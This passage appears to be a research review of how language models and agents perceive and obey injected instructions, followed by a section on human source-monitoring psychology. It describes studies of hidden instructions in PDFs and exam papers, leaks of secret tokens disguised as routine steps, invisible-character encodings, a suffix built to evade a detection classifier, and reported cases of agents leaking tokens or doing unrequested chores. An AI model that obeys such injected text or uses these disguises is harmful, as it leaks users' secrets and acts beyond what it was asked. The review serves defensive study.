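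On gpt-oss-20b, the role and behavioural directions overlapped substantially, and steering along the role direction alone changed attack success. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, steering along the role direction had no effect, while steering along the behavioural direction at a matched strength did. Userness also did not predict attack success on that model. The null steering result is more informative than Mogford's because the behavioural direction's effect served as a positive control. The causal role of perceived source may therefore differ between models, and most of the evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, which could be a favourable case.

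Subtracting the behavioural direction had to reduce obedience to injections, adding it had to increase obedience, and the model had to stay capable throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. The direction met all three criteria in four of five models. The fifth model already obeyed every injection in the test, so adding the direction could not increase obedience. The direction was weak or absent when the user had asked the model to follow a document's instructions, so it isn't simply a sign that the model is about to act.

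Steering with some directions that looked just as good failed to reduce attack success. One, which Russinovich calls a "prohibition" direction, separated new attacks cleanly, but attack success was 0.299 with steering and 0.303 without it. He concludes that this direction encodes the outcome of the decision rather than its cause.

Yu and colleagues found a similar split between predicting a model's behaviour and changing it. Their own role direction was the average difference between Qwen-2.5-7B's internal states when the user asked it to carry out commands and when the same commands were material to summarise. On AgentDojo, the position of the model's state along this direction separated hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.835. But in the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat application, subtracting the direction left attack success close to its baseline of 34.6%, while subtracting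 one fitted to hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the role direction lowered attack success from 32.5% to 31.6%, and subtracting the fitted one lowered it to 19.5%.

Another of their experiments seems at first to contradict this. They took 100 pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, and swapped only the component of the hidden state along the role direction. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, whereas swapping everything else changed it in only 4% to 7%.

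However, both requests were genuine user instructions, so a direction that carried only role should have had nearly the same value in both states. Swapping that value could change which tool the model called only if the direction also carried information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues accept that the experiment measures sensitivity to the direction and does not isolate role. They also warn that a successful patch doesn't establish how the unmodified model uses the direction.

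### Where replacing a state reverses compliance

Wen and colleagues asked at which layers changing the model's internal state can reverse its compliance, without assuming that compliance depends on perceived source. Their main model, the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, acted as a customer service agent for a fictional company. They gave it 300 queries, including harmless questions, blunt attempts to override the system prompt and attempts disguised as stories. Most of these attacks arrived in the user's message, so they were direct injections.

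A linear probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but patching the average state from resistant runs into complying runs, at the last token of the prompt, had little effect up to layer 18. The effect rose sharply from layer 19, and at layer 24 the patch turned compliance into resistance in about 90% of cases. Across the models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the peak reversal rate in this setting was 77% to 92%, and the peak layer was 63% to 91% of the way through the network.

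The same-prompt control confirmed that the patch wasn't just carrying over content from a different prompt. The table shows how often the model resisted after different patches at layer 24, on prompts that sometimes produced compliance and sometimes resistance.

| State put in at the last token | Share of runs that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of resistant runs | 0.93 |
| Resistant run with matching content | 0.87 |
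| Average of compliant runs | 0.54 |
| Random change of the same size | 0.15 |

Patching in the average compliant state barely changed behaviour, and random noise reduced resistance, so the increase in resistance is specific to resistant states. No patch up to layer 16 changed the rate by more than 0.09.

Replacing the whole state at layer 24, two-thirds of the way through the model, reversed 90.5% of cases, but replacing only the output of the layer's attention or of its other main component reversed 21.4%. Most of the signal had therefore arrived from earlier layers, so the patches don't quite show that the model recognises an attack at once and decides what to do about it at layer 24. Wen and colleagues describe the layer as a point of leverage, not the place where the model computes its decision.

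The early patches may also have failed because the researchers overwrote activations only at the last token. The attack's own tokens kept their original activations, so later layers could still draw information about the attack from them. The August steering experiment changed gpt-oss-20b's behaviour by intervening at layer 11 of 24, well before the last third. The layer at which an intervention works probably depends on which tokens it changes.

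In the late layers, the state at the last token also strongly influences the first word of the answer. A patch from a run that was about to refuse may only make the model start with an apology, after which the rest of a refusal follows. The patch would still have a causal effect, but on how the answer begins rather than on any earlier judgement about the attack.

### Varied wording, indirect injections and agents

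The effect was much weaker on attacks that the researchers had not written. On injections from two public datasets, the reversal rate still peaked at layer 24, but the peak fell to 12.2% of 90 cases, compared with 1.1% for random noise. Averages from resistant runs on the same datasets worked no better than averages from the customer service queries, so a mismatch between the two sets of prompts doesn't explain the fall. Wen and colleagues attribute it to more varied phrasing, which makes the difference between resistant and compliant states less consistent. Two other public collections, with more uniform phrasing, gave reversal rates of 66% and 70%. The location of the effect therefore generalises better than its size, though the evidence for the location comes mostly from one small model.

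A different problem arose with indirect injections, which Wen and colleagues hid in simulated search results on 300 topics. Qwen3-4B complied in 150 of 600 cases. Patching in the average state from cases where the model resisted reversed 43.3% of these at the last layer, but a random vector of the same size reversed exactly as many. With so many topics, the average seems to have reflected mostly what the documents were about.

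They then took a resistant state from the direct attacks and applied it to 44 compliant cases from a smaller set of indirect injections. At layer 24, it reversed 95.5% of them, compared with 15.9% for the indirect set's own average. So a state that blocks direct attacks can also block indirect ones. It is less clear whether the model normally resists both in the same way, since a transferred refusal might work on almost any prompt.

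The late effect of patching disappeared in agents. Wen and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on two agent benchmarks and patched either the last token of the prompt or the token at which the agent committed to the attacker's action. Neither patch had more effect than random noise at any layer, although the presence of an attack could still be decoded perfectly from the first layer. The effect was also weak when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first (a peak of 21%), and almost absent in a larger Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its parameters (6%, against 4% for noise). An agent decides over many generated tokens, so there may be no single state to replace.

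Russinovich's results on one type of attack fit this explanation. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent makes a legitimate tool call but uses a value the attacker chose, such as the wrong recipient for a message. Probes on the injected text did no better than chance at predicting whether the agent would do this (an AUROC of 0.53). Probes reached 0.82 to 0.90 where the agent wrote the value, typically more than a thousand characters into its output. But steering along the direction found there made no detectable difference, with 4 successful attacks out of 65 compared with 5. The model had apparently already made the decision in its written reasoning before the probes could detect it.

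### What the early signal contains

A first-layer probe that detects attacks almost perfectly is probably detecting their distinctive words. After one layer, a model has done very little processing to work out what a sentence asks for, let alone who is asking, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model perceives attacks immediately.

Wen and colleagues' detection tests suggest that the early signal mostly reflects the words used. A first-layer classifier distinguished attacks from ordinary customer questions with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.888 against 100 harmless questions written with attack-like vocabulary, while a layer-24 classifier reached 0.993. The researchers then replaced some letters in the attacks with similar-looking digits, which a person can still read easily. The first-layer classifier caught only 13.3% of these attacks, while the layer-24 classifier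 caught all of them. The layer-24 classifier also caught attacks disguised with synonyms, inserted noise and invisible characters.

The early signal is a poor candidate for perception of an instruction, because perception should persist when the spelling changes slightly and this signal does not. The signal at layer 24 does persist, and it is much closer to a representation of the instruction's meaning.

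Wen and colleagues interpret the layer-24 signal as the model's decision to comply, which seems doubtful. They trained the classifier to separate attacks from harmless questions, and it flags attacks whether or not the model follows them. Qwen3-4B resisted most of the attacks in the main set, but the signal was present in nearly all of them, so it can't be a decision to comply. Wen and colleagues also optimised a suffix to hide attacks from the classifier. The suffix cut detection from 100% to 48% while the model kept complying, so compliance evidently didn't require the signal at full strength.

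Gupta and Tembey describe another 2026 study, *BASIS*, that measured the two kinds of information separately. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly across six models, but its score predicted which injections would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953. Both kinds of information are present before the model starts to write. Even the success probe may only reflect a decision made elsewhere, as Russinovich's prohibition direction did.

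This affects how to classify an agent's failures. In Dong and colleagues' data, the probe isn't needed to classify the turns in which the agent recognised the risk and still failed to defend itself, because the trace contains the recognition. Where the agent never considered the risk in its trace, the probe is the only evidence that the model registered anything. Unless the probe also stays accurate on altered spelling and on harmless text with similar vocabulary, the model may have registered only typical attack wording in some of those turns.

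## How visibility and wording change compliance

If a model recognizes attacks mainly by their typical wording, it may follow an instruction that lacks that wording even when it has detected something odd in the text. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless case involving an algebra quiz.

### A question that was not on the page

Howard made two PDF versions of the quiz. Both showed the same five questions and an optional challenge when printed, but the second also contained text that software could extract and readers would not see. This hidden text included a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation, and instructions for the AI solver to identify its provider and version, produce a cryptographic signature, and reproduce a line from a horror film.

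He gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary file, both assistants answered only the printed questions. With the altered file, both also solved the sixth question correctly. Claude wrote that the question was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included it for completeness. Codex also wrote that the question was not part of the visible quiz, and said it was treating "embedded AI-directed notes" as content and not as instructions. Neither assistant followed the other hidden requests.

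Codex's answer sheet shows two of the four outcomes. Codex noticed notes addressed to an AI and did not follow them. It could also read the sixth question, which was hidden only from people, and it answered that question despite noticing that it was missing from the visible page.

Unlike the other requests, the sixth question fitted the task of answering a quiz. But it also looked like the rest of the quiz, addressed nobody in particular, and didn't ask for anything an assistant might want to protect. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so we can't tell from his four answer sheets which of these differences mattered.

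A model may follow an instruction that doesn't fit the task if it arrives in the user's own message. The Korean journalist 설 (2026) reports in *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* that a history professor in Mississippi hid an instruction in white text in an exam question about the Industrial Revolution, asking for an unrelated word to be worked into the answer. Of 35 students, 32 handed in answers containing the word. According to the professor, they had pasted the whole question into an AI assistant, which would have received the hidden line with a user tag. Users do make odd requests, and an assistant should normally follow harmless ones. These figures don't give a compliance rate, though, because nobody knows how many students used an assistant or which assistants they used.

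### Whether answering it was a mistake

In Kariyappa and Suh's terms, the sixth question became an active instruction when the user asked for answers to the quiz, much as an email becomes a request to act on when the user asks for a reply. This assumes "the quiz" means everything in the file. If it means only the printed page, the user didn't ask for an answer to the sixth question.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for model behavior, gives quoted text and tool results no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. A request to answer a quiz arguably gives the quiz authority to set the questions. In one of the spec's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page. The assistant should point out the suspicious steps and ask before taking them. When the origin of an instruction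 is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards asking before any action that could do significant harm. Answering an extra quadratic in a quiz would do almost no harm, and the user can delete the answer.

Anthropic's rule that Claude should treat instructions in a document as information supports the same conclusion. A teacher would want to know that the file contained a question that wasn't visible on the page, and Claude reported it. Solving the question and flagging it therefore looks like a defensible reading of an ambiguous request. Solving it without comment would have been worse, because the teacher might have handed out an answer sheet that didn't match the quiz.

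Howard objects that he authorised an answer sheet for the quiz, not obedience to all the text that software could extract from the file. His objection is stronger when the extra work has more serious consequences. Suppose a company asks an assistant to pay the invoices listed in a PDF, and the file contains five visible invoices and one invisible one. The sixth invoice fits the task as well as the sixth question fitted the quiz, but if the assistant pays it, mentioning it in a footnote won't recover the money. The invisibility is also evidence of what the user intended, since a user who checked the page before sending it can't have meant to include something it didn't show.

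It is hard to write a rule that handles both cases. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that applies written rules to decide whether a text contains an injection. For agents that use tools, one rule exempts harmless instructions that the task requires, and another exempts content from the source the user named, such as Alice's email when the user asked the agent to read it. Taken literally, the exemption for named sources would cover the invisible invoice and everything in Howard's file, including the request for the assistant's identity.

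### Fit with the task in larger tests

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested on a larger scale how an instruction's fit with the task affects compliance, using agents that work through the command line. They removed a necessary detail from the user's request in each of 89 existing tasks and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a program. Next to this *cue* they placed a *distractor*, a plausible but unnecessary chore such as saving a piece of system information to a file. An agent that ignored every embedded instruction would fail the task, and one that obeyed them all would also do the chore.

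They scored the two abilities separately and multiplied them:

U = P(agent solves the task | cue appeared, and the agent can solve the fully specified version)

R = 1 − P(agent does the chore | distractor appeared)

T = U × R

GPT-5.5 used the cues well (U = 0.85) but resisted only 27% of the distractors, so its overall score was 0.23. Claude Opus 4.7 used the cues slightly less well (U = 0.77) but resisted 94% of the distractors, for a score of 0.72. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted 12%. Across ten agents, skill at the original tasks poorly predicted how well an agent used the cues while resisting the distractors.

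In one task, the agents had to recover records from a damaged database, and the distractor was a request for the operating system's kernel version. All three models noticed the request, but their traces suggest that they differed in whether they treated it as part of their job. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the request because it had not come from the user. GPT-5.5 listed it among the task's requirements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a secondary task.

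Mavali and colleagues then varied how closely the distractor matched the work. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model, resisted 88% of distractors written without any knowledge of the task, 68% of those that suited the surrounding files, and 50% of those that suited the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Removing the useful cue beside the distractor made both models 9 to 19 percentage points less likely to follow the distractor, apparently because an irrelevant instruction is more credible next to a useful one.

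This is good evidence that fit raises compliance, but it doesn't show how. The scores count a distractor as seen if it appeared in the agent's terminal output, but an agent might skim past a line unrelated to its work. Fit could therefore make an agent more likely to notice an instruction, as well as more likely to accept one it has noticed. The chores were also harmless, and programmers do leave notes in their projects for others to act on, so an agent that does such a chore has overstepped less than one that leaks a password.

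Defences against prompt injection handled the mixture badly. One defence, which rewrites tool results to remove instructions, cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini did the chores from 0.65 to 0.03, but it also removed the cues, so the share of tasks the agent solved fell from 0.36 to 0.01. Another defence asked the model whether each step served the user's goal. It worked much better on GPT-5.4 mini, which did the chores at a rate of 0.07 and solved 0.33 of the tasks, but not on the two other models tested.

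Fit matters less in models that follow almost every instruction. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, six open models wrote questions about document passages and then answered them, with an instruction planted in the middle of each passage. When told to include a given phrase somewhere in the answer, all six complied 93% to 99% of the time. When told to reply with only the phrase, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, complied 62% of the time and often put the phrase before its normal answer. Four of the larger models complied at least 99% of the time.

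When an instruction openly conflicted with the task, the larger Qwen3 models obeyed it more often than the smallest one. When asked to summarise a passage that contained an instruction not to summarise it, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed the instruction in the passage 26% of the time, compared with 74% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 95% for the 32-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, the smallest model complied less because it mostly lacked the ability to carry out the competing instruction. If so, inability is a third reason an instruction can fail, besides the model not perceiving it or refusing to follow it.

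### Instructions that a model has to decode

Howard's assistants could read the hidden question as easily as the visible ones. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) made the hidden text hard for models to read too. He asked trivia questions and inserted an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a wrong answer. To follow it, a model had to notice the characters and convert them back into letters.

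Graves tested five models, two encodings and several levels of help. With no hint, the model received only the question and the invisible characters. For a partial hint, he used the system prompt to name the characters and say that they encoded a hidden instruction. A full hint also included steps for decoding it. He ran each condition with and without a tool that let the model run Python code. He counted a run as compliance only if the answer contained the hidden word and not the correct one.

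With neither hints nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. The tool alone raised this to at most 11%. With both, compliance reached 98% to 100% in the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. Across all hint levels, the tool raised average compliance from 0.8% to 49.2% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.1% to 20.6% in GPT-5.2.

Most of the models behind the 1.1% figure had probably failed to read the hidden instruction, since the same models often obeyed the same kind of instruction once they could decode it. In a table of attack success rates, this failure would look like excellent robustness. The effect of the tool is the best evidence for this explanation, because the ability to run code doesn't make a hidden message more legitimate. The difference between encodings also supports it. With hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in one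 encoding and almost none in the other, but a model refusing on principle would have had no reason to treat the two encodings differently.

The effect of hints is harder to interpret. A system prompt that announces a hidden instruction and explains how to read it helps the model perceive the instruction, but it also suggests that its author wants the model to do something with the instruction. Graves acknowledges that an attacker who controls only a web page or document couldn't supply such hints, and treats the hinted results as a measure of capability.

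Graves scored only the final answers. To separate failed decoding from refusal, a researcher could ask the model to write out the hidden text without acting on it, or check its code for a successful decoding. If the model decoded the instruction and still gave the right answer, it clearly perceived the instruction but did not follow it.

He did vary the wording. In one condition, the hidden text openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, as a typical attack does. The table gives the compliance rates he reports, averaged over runs with and without the tool.

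| Model | Plain request (%) | Override language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Graves concludes that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 have learned to resist explicit attack language, and that its commanding tone may have made Claude Sonnet 4 more obedient. The drops are plausible, but the rise in Sonnet 4 is probably an artefact. The override language always came with full decoding instructions, whereas the averages for the plain request seem to include the runs without hints, where compliance was close to zero. (Counting three plain conditions for every override condition reproduces the overall rates that Graves reports.)

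If we leave out the runs without hints and assume each condition had the same number of runs, the plain request would have succeeded roughly 63% to 66% of the time on Sonnet 4. That is slightly above the 59.6% for override language, so the rise disappears. With the same correction, the drops become larger on Opus 4, where compliance falls from about 45–48% to 23.9%, and on GPT-5.2, where it falls from about 15–18% to 6.1%. Haiku 4.5's small, statistically insignificant rise also becomes a drop. So the data fit a simpler account in which attack language lowered compliance in every model that complied often enough for the effect to be measured well.

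### The same leak as an open request and as a routine step

In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), wording had a much larger effect. The agent had to summarise a web page. Its context also held a made-up secret token and a policy against sending the token anywhere except one trusted address. The page contained an instruction that, if followed, would send the token elsewhere. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when reading a clean page and leaked it when reading the altered one.

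GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 runs with ten kinds of openly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then disguised the attacks. Some versions presented the leak as an ordinary technical step, such as by making the token look like a required part of a routine message, and others gave the attacker's address a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of runs with the disguised attacks, including every run with two of the versions. GPT-4o-mini leaked it in 62.5%. Three of four small open models also became much more likely to leak it, while the fourth, Mistral-7B, barely changed.

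Rahman and Kim found that the confidentiality policy had little effect on this result. Without the policy, GPT-4o still ignored every openly worded attack, and its leak rate on the disguised versions went from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference within the noise. They conclude that the model ignores the open request because it doesn't read like part of the task, and that the disguises work by making it read that way rather than by overcoming a refusal.

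That seems right for the versions that disguise what the agent is doing, but the imitation addresses work differently. In one of those runs, the agent wrote that it was posting the content to "the trusted collector", so it may have believed it was obeying its policy. It had mistaken the destination, which is a different error from mistaking a stranger's instruction for its user's.

Success rates depend heavily on the exact wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one successful disguise and ran each ten times on GPT-4o. The paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. For another disguise, the range was 0% to 70% and the mean 14%. Different disguises also worked on different models. One succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o-mini, and another succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and never on GPT-4o.

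With variation this wide, an average over a handful of wordings mostly reflects which wordings the researchers happened to write. An attacker needs only one that works, and Rahman and Kim estimate that trying three paraphrases of the stronger disguise would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Inventing a new attack by hand was harder than rewording a working one. When they wrote thirteen new pages around new pretexts, several of which they expected to work, none succeeded in 130 runs.

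All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the vulnerability may have shrunk since. Rahman and Kim also tested four kinds of page on the ChatGPT product, which leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. That result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%, and the secret could escape only through the assistant's reply. They don't know whether the model, a filter or the product's own instructions stopped the attacks. Guo and colleagues also found that the newest models followed almost none of their injections. But GPT-5.5 did most of the unnecessary chores in Mavali and colleagues' tests, which suggests that newer models can still mistake a routine-looking instruction for part of the task, at least when it is harmless.

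### Judging a page and acting on it

GPT-4o-mini reliably detected the disguised instructions when that was its only task. Rahman and Kim asked it whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 pages that did and no clean ones. As an agent, the same model had carried out these instructions in 62.5% of runs.

This resembles Kariyappa and Suh's result, in which Gemma failed to obey a rule but reported that it had been broken. The same caution applies, because the question told the model what to look for. The clean pages were also an easy test of false alarms. Ordinary software documentation often tells readers to include a token in a message, and a detector that flagged all such pages would not be very useful.

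Unlike the agent, the detector was judging instead of acting, and it had a list of suspicious behaviours. Rahman and Kim tried to separate the effects of these two differences by giving the list to the acting model as part of its policy. The table shows how often GPT-4o leaked the token under each policy when the page disguised the leak as routine.

| Policy given to the acting model | Leak rate (%) |
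|---|---|
| No confidentiality policy | 38.1 |
| General rule against disclosure | 31.9 |
| List of forbidden behaviours, with a clause covering any form of disclosure | 0 |
| List of forbidden behaviours, without that clause | 48.8 |

The zero leak rate shows that GPT-4o could summarise the page and still protect the token if its policy was broad enough. But the list alone didn't help, even though it named much the same behaviours as the detector's question. The higher leak rate of 48.8% is only weak evidence that the list made things worse, because it comes from 80 runs and the general rule's leak rate was 40.0% in another of Rahman and Kim's tests.

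Being told what to look for doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between judging and acting. A model whose only job is to decide whether an instruction is suspicious has to consider that question. An agent with the same list has to start checking the page against it on its own, while writing a summary. Kariyappa and Suh's reminders prompted a model to make that check and improved obedience, possibly for the same reason.

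The comparison is still loose because the judge was GPT-4o-mini and the acting model was GPT-4o, and the list was given to the judge as a question but to the acting model as a prohibition. A policy that forbids every form of disclosure could also stop the leak by restricting what the agent is allowed to do, without making it any better at recognising an attack. A cleaner experiment would use one model and one list throughout, with the model judging some pages, acting on others, and judging the rest before acting on them.

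### Two opposite effects of salience

How much an instruction stands out from the text around it, its *salience*, has two effects on compliance. A more conspicuous instruction is easier to perceive, but it can also be easier to recognise as an attack. Leaving aside cases where a model acts on an instruction without any sign of having recognised it, the two effects multiply:

P(followed) = P(perceived) × P(followed | perceived)

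Suppose a model perceives a deeply buried instruction 5% of the time and follows it whenever it does. It perceives a plainly written instruction 90% of the time and follows it in half of those cases. It always perceives a loud demand to abandon its task, but follows it only 5% of the time. The attack success rates are then 5%, 45% and 5%. The buried instruction and the loud demand have the same rate, even though the model rarely perceives the buried instruction and nearly always rejects the loud demand after perceiving it.

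No single study has varied salience step by step while measuring both perception and obedience, so the evidence comes from separate measurements. *Self-Study Reconsidered* found that placing a banner above a paragraph to announce its importance, without changing the paragraph, raised the share of generated questions that drew on it from 25.2% to 36.3%. This measures attention rather than obedience, but a model has to notice an instruction before it can follow it. Layout also affected obedience, with Llama-3.1-8B following an embedded instruction 55.8% of the time when the instruction took up one line and 87.7% when it was a full paragraph. The paragraph may have been easier to notice, or it may have looked more official.

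Two results suggest that salience can reduce compliance. One is the drop with override language in Reverse CAPTCHA, and the other comes from *The Framing Gap*. Rahman and Kim took a page that worked every time on GPT-4o and changed only the name of the item that the token was supposed to fill, along with a short matching justification. The attack failed in all 20 runs when the name described a login credential, and succeeded in 10 of 40 when it was an arbitrary technical label. The model's own policy already treated the token as confidential, so calling it a credential added no information, but the word seems to have triggered a caution that the policy had not.

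Gupta and Tembey's probe results are consistent with this, since the injections that failed were easier to detect in the model's activations than those that succeeded.

Which effect is stronger depends on the model. A blunt request for the token succeeded in 70% of runs on Llama-3.1-8B and in none on GPT-4o. Standing out mostly helps an instruction when the model has little resistance. Most of the open models in *Self-Study Reconsidered* obeyed even a demand to discard the whole answer. A model trained on attacks has learned to reject text that looks like one, so an attacker does better with an instruction that looks ordinary. Howard's sixth question was very ordinary, and both assistants answered it after noticing that it was hidden.

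Filters are also better at catching conspicuous instructions. *Self-Study Reconsidered* tested a filter that deletes sentences and paragraphs containing typical override phrases or policy-like language. It cut average compliance from 87.7% to 12.6% and kept nearly all of the clean text, so it worked very well against the conspicuous passages in that experiment. But it would have had no reason to delete an instruction without those features, such as a quadratic equation in a quiz.

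## How people judge where information came from

People often have to decide whether they saw something, read about it, heard it from a friend or only imagined it. Psychologists call the processes behind these decisions *source monitoring*. Much of the research builds on a framework from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) for explaining why people usually get the source right but sometimes get it badly wrong.

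### Memories without labels

The framework's main claim is that people infer a memory's origin from its features, because the memory usually has no label identifying where it came from. These features include perceptual details such as colours and voices, the time and place, the meaning of what happened, the accompanying emotions, and traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of forming a mental image. For example, if you remember the sound of a news story but no pictures, you might conclude that you heard it on the radio.

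This works because different kinds of experience tend to leave different kinds of memory. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, which shares its title with the 1993 paper, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain that memories of imagined events typically contain less perceptual and spatial detail than memories of real ones, and more information about the mental work that produced them. But the two kinds overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Someone who treats vividness as a sign of reality will therefore usually be right but occasionally mistake a dream for an event, so on this account the same process produces both correct judgments and errors.

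Most source judgments are quick and *heuristic*. For example, people may conclude that an event happened because their memory of it is vivid. People can also judge *systematically*, by retrieving other information and reasoning about it. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. Systematic judgments are slower, and people make them more often when a mistake would have serious consequences.

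Quick judgments about where information came from can rest on poor evidence. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people read some words and heard others. At the test, words flashed up briefly and people tried to identify them. People were more likely to say they had seen a word before if they could identify it, even if they had only heard it or had never studied it. They apparently took the ease of reading a word as a sign that they had read it earlier.

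Johnson and Mitchell list several conditions that make errors more common. Similar sources are harder to tell apart, and hurried or distracted people accept weaker evidence when judging a source. If people are distracted during the original event, the details that would identify the source may never become linked to the rest of the memory.

A fairly undifferentiated memory can be enough to tell you that you have met a piece of information before, but naming its source takes more complete information, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. Someone can therefore be sure they have heard a statistic without knowing whether it came from a newspaper or a neighbour.

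### Telling thoughts from perceptions

*Reality monitoring* is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person thought or imagined from what they perceived. Johnson and C. L. Raye introduced the idea in 1981, and it later became part of the broader framework. If the idea is right, people should more easily mistake imagined events for real ones when the imagining resembles perception. In a 1988 experiment by Johnson and two colleagues, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own.

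Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested the prediction with 45 adults and 288 familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs". For each pair, people saw or heard either both words or only the first, in which case they had to imagine the second. They then said the pair aloud or in their heads. After each set of 24 pairs, they were given 36 first words, 12 of them new, and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not met the pair before.

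People recognised pairs better when they had completed them themselves. The recognition score, the rate of correct recognitions minus the rate of false ones, was 89.8% for imagined pairs and 82.8% for perceived ones. It was also higher for pairs spoken aloud (89.4%) than for pairs said silently (83.2%).

People identified the source of the pairs they recognised more accurately when they had studied them by eye than by ear. Garrison and colleagues had predicted this, because saying a word, even silently, is more like hearing it than seeing it. Speaking aloud also improved accuracy. This was harder to predict, because speaking adds sound and movement to the memory of every pair, which could have made the perceived and imagined pairs more alike. Since accuracy improved, speaking must have added something that helped people distinguish them.

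People more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember coming up with a word. If they don't remember doing so, they conclude that the word came from outside.

The measure may exaggerate this bias. Garrison and colleagues counted confusions as a share of all errors on that kind of pair, and the only other error was to call an old pair new. Suppose people confuse the source of 10 perceived pairs and 10 imagined pairs, and call another 10 perceived pairs but only 5 imagined pairs new. Confusions then make up 50% of the errors on perceived pairs and 67% of those on imagined pairs, although they were equally common. Since people did recognise imagined pairs better, some of the difference probably arose this way. The bias itself is well supported, because in earlier studies people who wrongly recognised a word they had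 never studied also tended to attribute it to the outside world.

### Asking eyewitnesses for the source

Source confusion matters in court because a witness may have read about a crime or answered questions about it before testifying. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) reviews the experiments that made this problem well known. In one from 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When these people later chose between slides of the two signs, they picked the wrong one more often than people who had not been asked a misleading question. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*.

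Loftus at first thought that the new information replaced the old memory. Under the source monitoring framework, a witness might instead remember a detail from the question or a newspaper accurately but mistake it for something they saw. In that case, asking a different kind of question might prevent the error.

D. Stephen Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989, in two experiments that Nuest describes. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them the text was accurate, and for the other half it mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. They then took one of two surprise memory tests. In the yes/no test, they said whether each item had been in the picture. In the source test, they said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

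On the yes/no test, people who had read the misleading text often said that objects from the text had been in the picture. People who took the source test did not show this misinformation effect. Both groups had seen the same picture and read the same text, so those who took the yes/no test presumably also had the information they needed to avoid the error but didn't use it. An object from the text feels familiar, and a person answering yes or no may accept that as enough evidence that they saw it. On the source test, people can choose the text as the source of the familiarity, which gives them a reason to examine the memory more closely.

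The first experiment left two less interesting explanations possible. People who knew they had only read about an object might still have said it was "present in the picture" because they trusted the text. People taking the source test were also told that some items might have appeared only in the text, which could have served as a warning. Lindsay and Johnson got the same results in a second experiment, in which they asked the yes/no group whether they remembered *seeing* each item, and removed the warning from the source test.

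Lindsay and Johnson presented the text straight after the picture and tested people without a long delay, whereas real witnesses may testify months or years after a crime. Nuest suspected that people would find it harder to identify sources after a longer gap, so he repeated the second experiment with a one-week delay. The source test still prevented the misinformation effect. He also found that people who scored high on a mental imagery test remembered the picture better but were more easily misled. The framework can explain both results, since picturing what one reads adds some of the visual detail that normally indicates a memory came from seeing.

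Older adults are generally worse at source monitoring, but the source test seems to help them too. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* used a similar design with 128 older people, who also wrote descriptions of the scene before and after reading the text. The misleading text affected those who took the yes/no test but not those who took the source test.

Asking people about their memories can make them more or less suggestible. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* examined the effect of adding a memory test between the original event and the final source test. The added test helped people distinguish the sources when every item on the final test came from only one source, but it made them confuse the sources more when some items had appeared in more than one. Real cases often resemble the second situation, because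 a newspaper will repeat much of what a witness saw. Lindsay and Johnson's tests also contained some items that had been in both the picture and the text, and the source question still worked, so repeated items don't cancel its benefit in every design.

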